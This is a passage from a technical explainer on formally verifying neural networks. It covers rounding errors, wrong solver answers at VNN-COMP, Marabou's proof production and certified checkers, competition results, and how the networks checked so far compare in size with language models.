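Copying an older controller is riskier. Komendantskaya considers a network that replaces a simple braking rule and must brake at least as hard as that rule whenever full braking can still prevent a collision. This requirement is enough for safety, but it also applies when the car in front is a kilometre away, so a network that satisfied it would brake at full strength there too. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows that an old controller's behaviour can differ from what safety requires. The control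 envelopes described earlier avoid this problem because they permit every safe action.

Requirements derived from physical laws are also useful because they show what the network's limit depends on. Suppose no trained network keeps the car's error below 1.25. The equation for the next position shows that a better sensor would help. If its error fell from 0.25 to 0.1 metres, the sensor would contribute at most 0.3 instead of 0.75, and the network's limit would rise to 1.7. The readings would also cover a smaller range, from −3.1 to 3.1. The user could then revise the requirement and still prove that the car stays on the road.

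Counterexamples often prompt such revisions. To correct the requirement instead of the network or the system, a user needs a reason that does not depend on the network, such as a measurement of the sensor or an expert's judgement that the behaviour is harmless. Without one, a user who keeps excluding counterexamples until the solver returns UNSAT will end up with a description of what the network already does.

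## How reliable the answers are and how large a network can be checked

A user can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but can't confirm an UNSAT answer this way, however many inputs they try. Unless the solver also produces a proof, the user has to trust its arithmetic and code.

### Counterexamples close to a limit

Running the network usually shows whether a reported counterexample is real, but not always. Suppose the two-neuron network, whose output is |x|, must stay below 1.00005 for every x between −1 and 1. This property holds, so the correct answer is UNSAT. But a program that tolerates an error of 0.0001 in each constraint would accept x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, even though this input is outside the allowed range.

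Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, allowed such errors. Ladner and colleagues point out that two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same query and both receive points. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks. If the output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample against tools that had answered UNSAT. They concede that fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but that the verdict still depends on how ONNX Runtime rounds.

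### Rounding in the solver

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A solver that didn't allow for this rounding error would treat 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 as false and could wrongly return UNSAT.

General-purpose logic solvers avoid the problem by calculating with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues decided against this for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. They used 64-bit numbers with three safeguards:

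- Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers.
- After every 5,000 pivots, it puts the current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies.
- If the total exceeds 0.000001, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots, which introduces less error than the long series it replaces.

Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues still state that the method does not guarantee correct answers. The check measures errors in the current values, but an UNSAT answer depends on bounds. If an inaccurate equation makes a bound slightly too tight, rebuilding the tableau later does not correct the bound, and the solver may discard a branch that contains a solution.

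### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a solver with perfect arithmetic may prove something about a slightly different function from the one that runs because, as Roy and colleagues point out, deployed networks round their numbers. The order of operations matters too. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

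Most networks use much smaller numbers, so their rounding errors are smaller too. But these errors can still determine which of two nearly equal scores is lower, and therefore which advice an aircraft receives.

One remedy is to prove the property with a margin. For φ3, the user could require some turn to beat "clear of conflict" by at least 0.01. The proof then also covers the deployed network if rounding always changes the difference between two scores by less than 0.01, which the user has to establish separately. Another remedy is to use a solver that includes rounding in its bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this, but its developers guarantee it only for CPU calculations, not for those on the graphics processors that make the tool fast on large networks.

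### Published cases of wrong answers

Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause wrong answers, and Marabou has given some. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report a fault that the developers of α,β-CROWN found in Marabou's results on vision transformers, which are image classifiers that multiply variables together and apply softmax. After a bound analysis, Marabou passed these queries to the optimiser Gurobi, which could answer "Infeasible" (meaning UNSAT) where the organisers expected counterexamples. In the 2024 edition, Brix and colleagues repeat that Marabou's developers are working on the problem, and Marabou did not enter the vision-transformer benchmark that year.

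The fault affected functions for which Marabou has only loose linear bounds, so it is not direct evidence against the ReLU results in earlier sections. But the φ2 query on which Reluplex and the 2026 tools disagree involves only ReLUs, so at least one solver was probably wrong there too.

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together for the main track of the 2026 competition:

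| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The total does not show how many tools wrongly answered UNSAT. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and answers UNSAT if the range it finds contains no violation, so its UNSAT answers are never proofs. Five tools do not appear in the table, including Vibecheck, which finished second. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

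Having no detected errors in the competition is only moderate evidence that a tool is reliable. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers normally notice a wrong UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The vision-transformer benchmark's developers warn that it may fail to reveal unreliable tools, because they removed most images for which a search could find a counterexample.

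Two other benchmarks test the tools themselves. SAT ReLU translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks. Half of the formulas are solvable, and the right answers are known in advance. Each network has a second output that rises above 0 whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1, which avoids the gap in the original hardness proof for Reluplex. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find them. A tool that answers UNSAT on such a query is wrong, even if no competing tool can find the counterexample.

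### Unsatisfiability proofs

A solver can also supply evidence for its UNSAT answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to write an unsatisfiability proof while it searches. The method relies on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. Take a set of equations, each with 0 on the right-hand side, and a lower and upper bound for every variable. According to the lemma, exactly one of these statements is true:

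- Some values within the bounds satisfy all the equations.
- Some weighted sum of the equations has a left-hand side that cannot be 0 anywhere within the bounds.

In the second case, the weights are the proof. The simplex method produces them as it runs, and anyone can check them with a little arithmetic.

The two-neuron network again provides an example. The query −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ y ≤ 2 has no solution. Its equations are

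E₁: z₁ − x = 0, E₂: z₂ + x = 0, E₃: y − h₁ − h₂ = 0.

The solver splits on the first ReLU. If it is active, z₁ is at least 0 and there is another equation, E₄: h₁ − z₁ = 0. If it is inactive, z₁ is at most 0 and h₁ is 0. The proof has four steps:

| Branch | Weighted sum | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | E₁ + E₂ | z₁ + z₂ = 0 | z₂ ≤ 0, so h₂ ≤ 0 |
| Active | E₁ + E₃ + E₄ | y − x − h₂ = 0 | Impossible, since the left side is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5 |
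| Inactive | E₂ | z₂ + x = 0 | z₂ ≤ 1, so h₂ ≤ 1 |
| Inactive | E₃ | y − h₁ − h₂ = 0 | Impossible, since the left side is at least 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5 |

The first and third rows are lemmas, which are bounds that follow partly from the ReLU and that later steps can use. The linear equations alone do not imply h₂ ≤ 0, because they do not connect h₂ with z₂.

Marabou stores these steps in a proof tree. Each case split creates two branches, and each branch ends in a leaf with a contradiction. A separate checker goes through the tree, recalculates the sums and confirms every lemma and leaf. It doesn't have to search or choose splits, so it can be much simpler than Marabou.

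Lemmas can also make the tree smaller. Isac and colleagues use a network that computes max(0, −2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂)) and ask whether its output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Their tree has two splits and three leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* proves a similar example with no splits. The inner maximum is never negative, so the outer one receives at most 0 and must output 0.

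### Proofs for the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original query. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou produced proof trees for 113 of 180 queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker certified over 99.99% of these leaves, and a general-purpose logic solver certified the rest, which would be fewer than 150.

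Some of the other 67 queries have counterexamples, so no unsatisfiability proof exists for them. If the 180 queries are φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, the 2026 competition results suggest that 135 of them are UNSAT. Marabou would then have produced proofs for about 84% of the UNSAT queries.

Some errors can go undetected even with a proof. The proof starts from the constraints Marabou built, so it would not reveal a mistake in reading the network file or in the user's specification. It also treats the network as a function on real numbers, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed version.

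Producing proofs also prevents the user from using some of Marabou's other features. For example, Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the proof mode did not work with parallel solving. Proofs can also take up a lot of memory, since the proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### A formally verified checker

Marabou's first checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a sceptical user could doubt the checker instead of the solver. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, written in Imandra. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the researchers could run the checker and prove theorems about the same code. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers.

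They proved the central step: if a weighted sum passes Imarabou's test, the linear constraints have no solution. They also proved several facts about the tree's structure, but have not yet proved that the whole program is correct. A complete proof has to cover the lemmas and show that the splits leave no case out. If a tree omitted the inactive branch in the example above, its remaining leaf would be valid but the conclusion would not follow.

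Exact arithmetic is slow. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) compares an earlier Imandra prototype with the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs. The prototype took about twice as long as the C++ checker when it skipped the lemmas and about 150 times as long when it checked everything. Desmartin and colleagues expect better data structures to reduce the slowdown. Until then, a user could run the fast checker routinely and use the exact one only for the few results a safety case depends on.

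### Proofs about simplified networks

Some verification tools save time through abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all of the original's. If the smaller network cannot violate the property, neither can the original. Until recently, proof-producing solvers could not use abstraction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two proofs, one that the smaller network satisfies the property and another that its outputs include all of the original's.

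Their method uses CORA, another verification tool, to remove neurons with similar ranges. For example, suppose two neurons always output between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next neuron adds their outputs. CORA can delete the two neurons and give the next one a bias that may take any value from 0.8 to 1. This range includes every sum the deleted neurons could produce, along with combinations that may never occur. If the solver finds a counterexample that works only in the smaller network, the method makes that network more precise and tries again. It attempts the two proofs only after an UNSAT answer.

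Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs, but they describe the method as work in progress and leave experiments for later. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs for UNSAT answers is a long-term goal of the competition, which in 2026 still required evidence only for counterexamples.

### Marabou's speed and competition results

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on the 745 queries mentioned earlier, giving each one processor core, 8 GB of memory and an hour per query. The queries included the robot's alternating loops and the activation patterns of digit classifiers. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on more than half of them, and its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. Part of the improvement came from preprocessing, where a better data structure made one step about 60 times faster.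 These results don't show how Marabou compares with other tools.

For that, the best source is the competition, which gives all tools equally expensive computers.

| Edition | Marabou's place | Tools in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2nd | 7 |
| 2024 | 3rd | 8 |
| 2025 | Absent | 7 |
| 2026 | Absent | 13 |

In 2023 Marabou had the highest score among tools that ran without a graphics processor. The 2024 report lists the same version of its code, so if the entry is correct, Marabou came third with year-old code. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, do not list it among the participants, and neither do Ladner and colleagues for 2026. Marabou's second place is therefore an old result, and the competition provides no measurement of its current speed.

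α,β-CROWN won all four editions. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%.

### How much of the competition tests other properties

Most queries in the competition still concern robustness. The benchmark descriptions give the following division of the 2026 main track:

| What the queries test | Benchmarks | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changes in images, sentences or camera position | 11 | 2,227 |
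| Other properties | 8 | 654 |
| A mixture of both | 2 | 182 |
| The reliability of the tools | 2 | 160 |
| Malware classification, with no published description | 1 | 150 |

About two-thirds of the queries test robustness, and nearly half of those come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. The score gives each benchmark equal weight, so robustness makes up slightly less than half of it. A high overall rank is therefore a weak guide for someone who wants to check a controller, and results on a benchmark that resembles the task are more useful.

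The eight benchmarks for other properties cover a wide range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Certificate that a drone's controller is stable | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Ten rules for aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Controller stays close to a linear function | 203,000 | 4 |
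| ml4acopf | Power-grid predictions obey physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| NN4Sys | Limited errors and monotonicity in computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 |
| cGAN | Generated picture shows a car at the requested distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Limit on the output of an artificial network | 17,000–67 million | 2 |

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. The largest networks here come from two benchmarks with only two and five inputs, so a solver can divide the input region into small boxes and check each one separately. This would be infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels.

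### What makes a query hard

The difficulty of verification depends less on the number of parameters than on how many ReLUs remain undecided after the solver calculates bounds. A wider input region usually leaves more of them undecided, which helps explain why Reluplex took much longer on φ1 than on φ4.

The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided ReLUs. Its developers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer ReLUs with a fixed phase. For example, if a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is active and outputs z. The formula

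2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

also gives z, but with two undecided ReLUs. Neither the function nor the input region has changed, yet the developers report that such queries are harder, and they allow three times as long for them.

Adding copies of the network multiplies the combinations of phases. When the copies describe successive decisions, the bounds also become looser, because the solver carries the uncertainty in one copy's output into the next.

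How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of the test images for one wide network when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range. For a network with the same layout trained for changes of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3%, even though each pixel could change four times as much. However, this second network classified only 58% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85% for the first.

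Counterexamples are generally easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient-based search and then a bound analysis, with no case splits. In the 2026 main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but 544 proofs, 27% as many. If a basic search finds violations, a user can correct the network before spending hours on a complete solver.

### Controllers and large models

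The controllers in the Marabou studies are tiny by current standards. The parameter counts for the robot and Aurora below follow from the layer sizes given earlier.

| Network | ReLUs in one copy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot robot | 32 | About 480 |
| Aurora | 48 | About 1,500 |
| One ACAS Xu network | 300 | About 13,000 |
| VGG16, largest network in the 2026 competition | – | 138 million |
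| Largest language models with published sizes | – | About a trillion or more |

A trillion-parameter model is roughly 75 million times the size of an aircraft network and 7,000 times the size of VGG16, an image classifier. The VGG16 queries cover less than the network's size suggests, because they test only robustness and some of them let just one of its 150,528 input values change.

The Decima scheduler and the steering network from the Vehicle study were much larger than the controllers in the table, but Decima's queries varied only one user's claims, and the steering task was almost linear.

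Language models also use a different architecture, the transformer, which multiplies variables and applies softmax in every layer. Marabou gave wrong answers on these operations in 2023. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark contains networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because its developers shrank them to make verification feasible.
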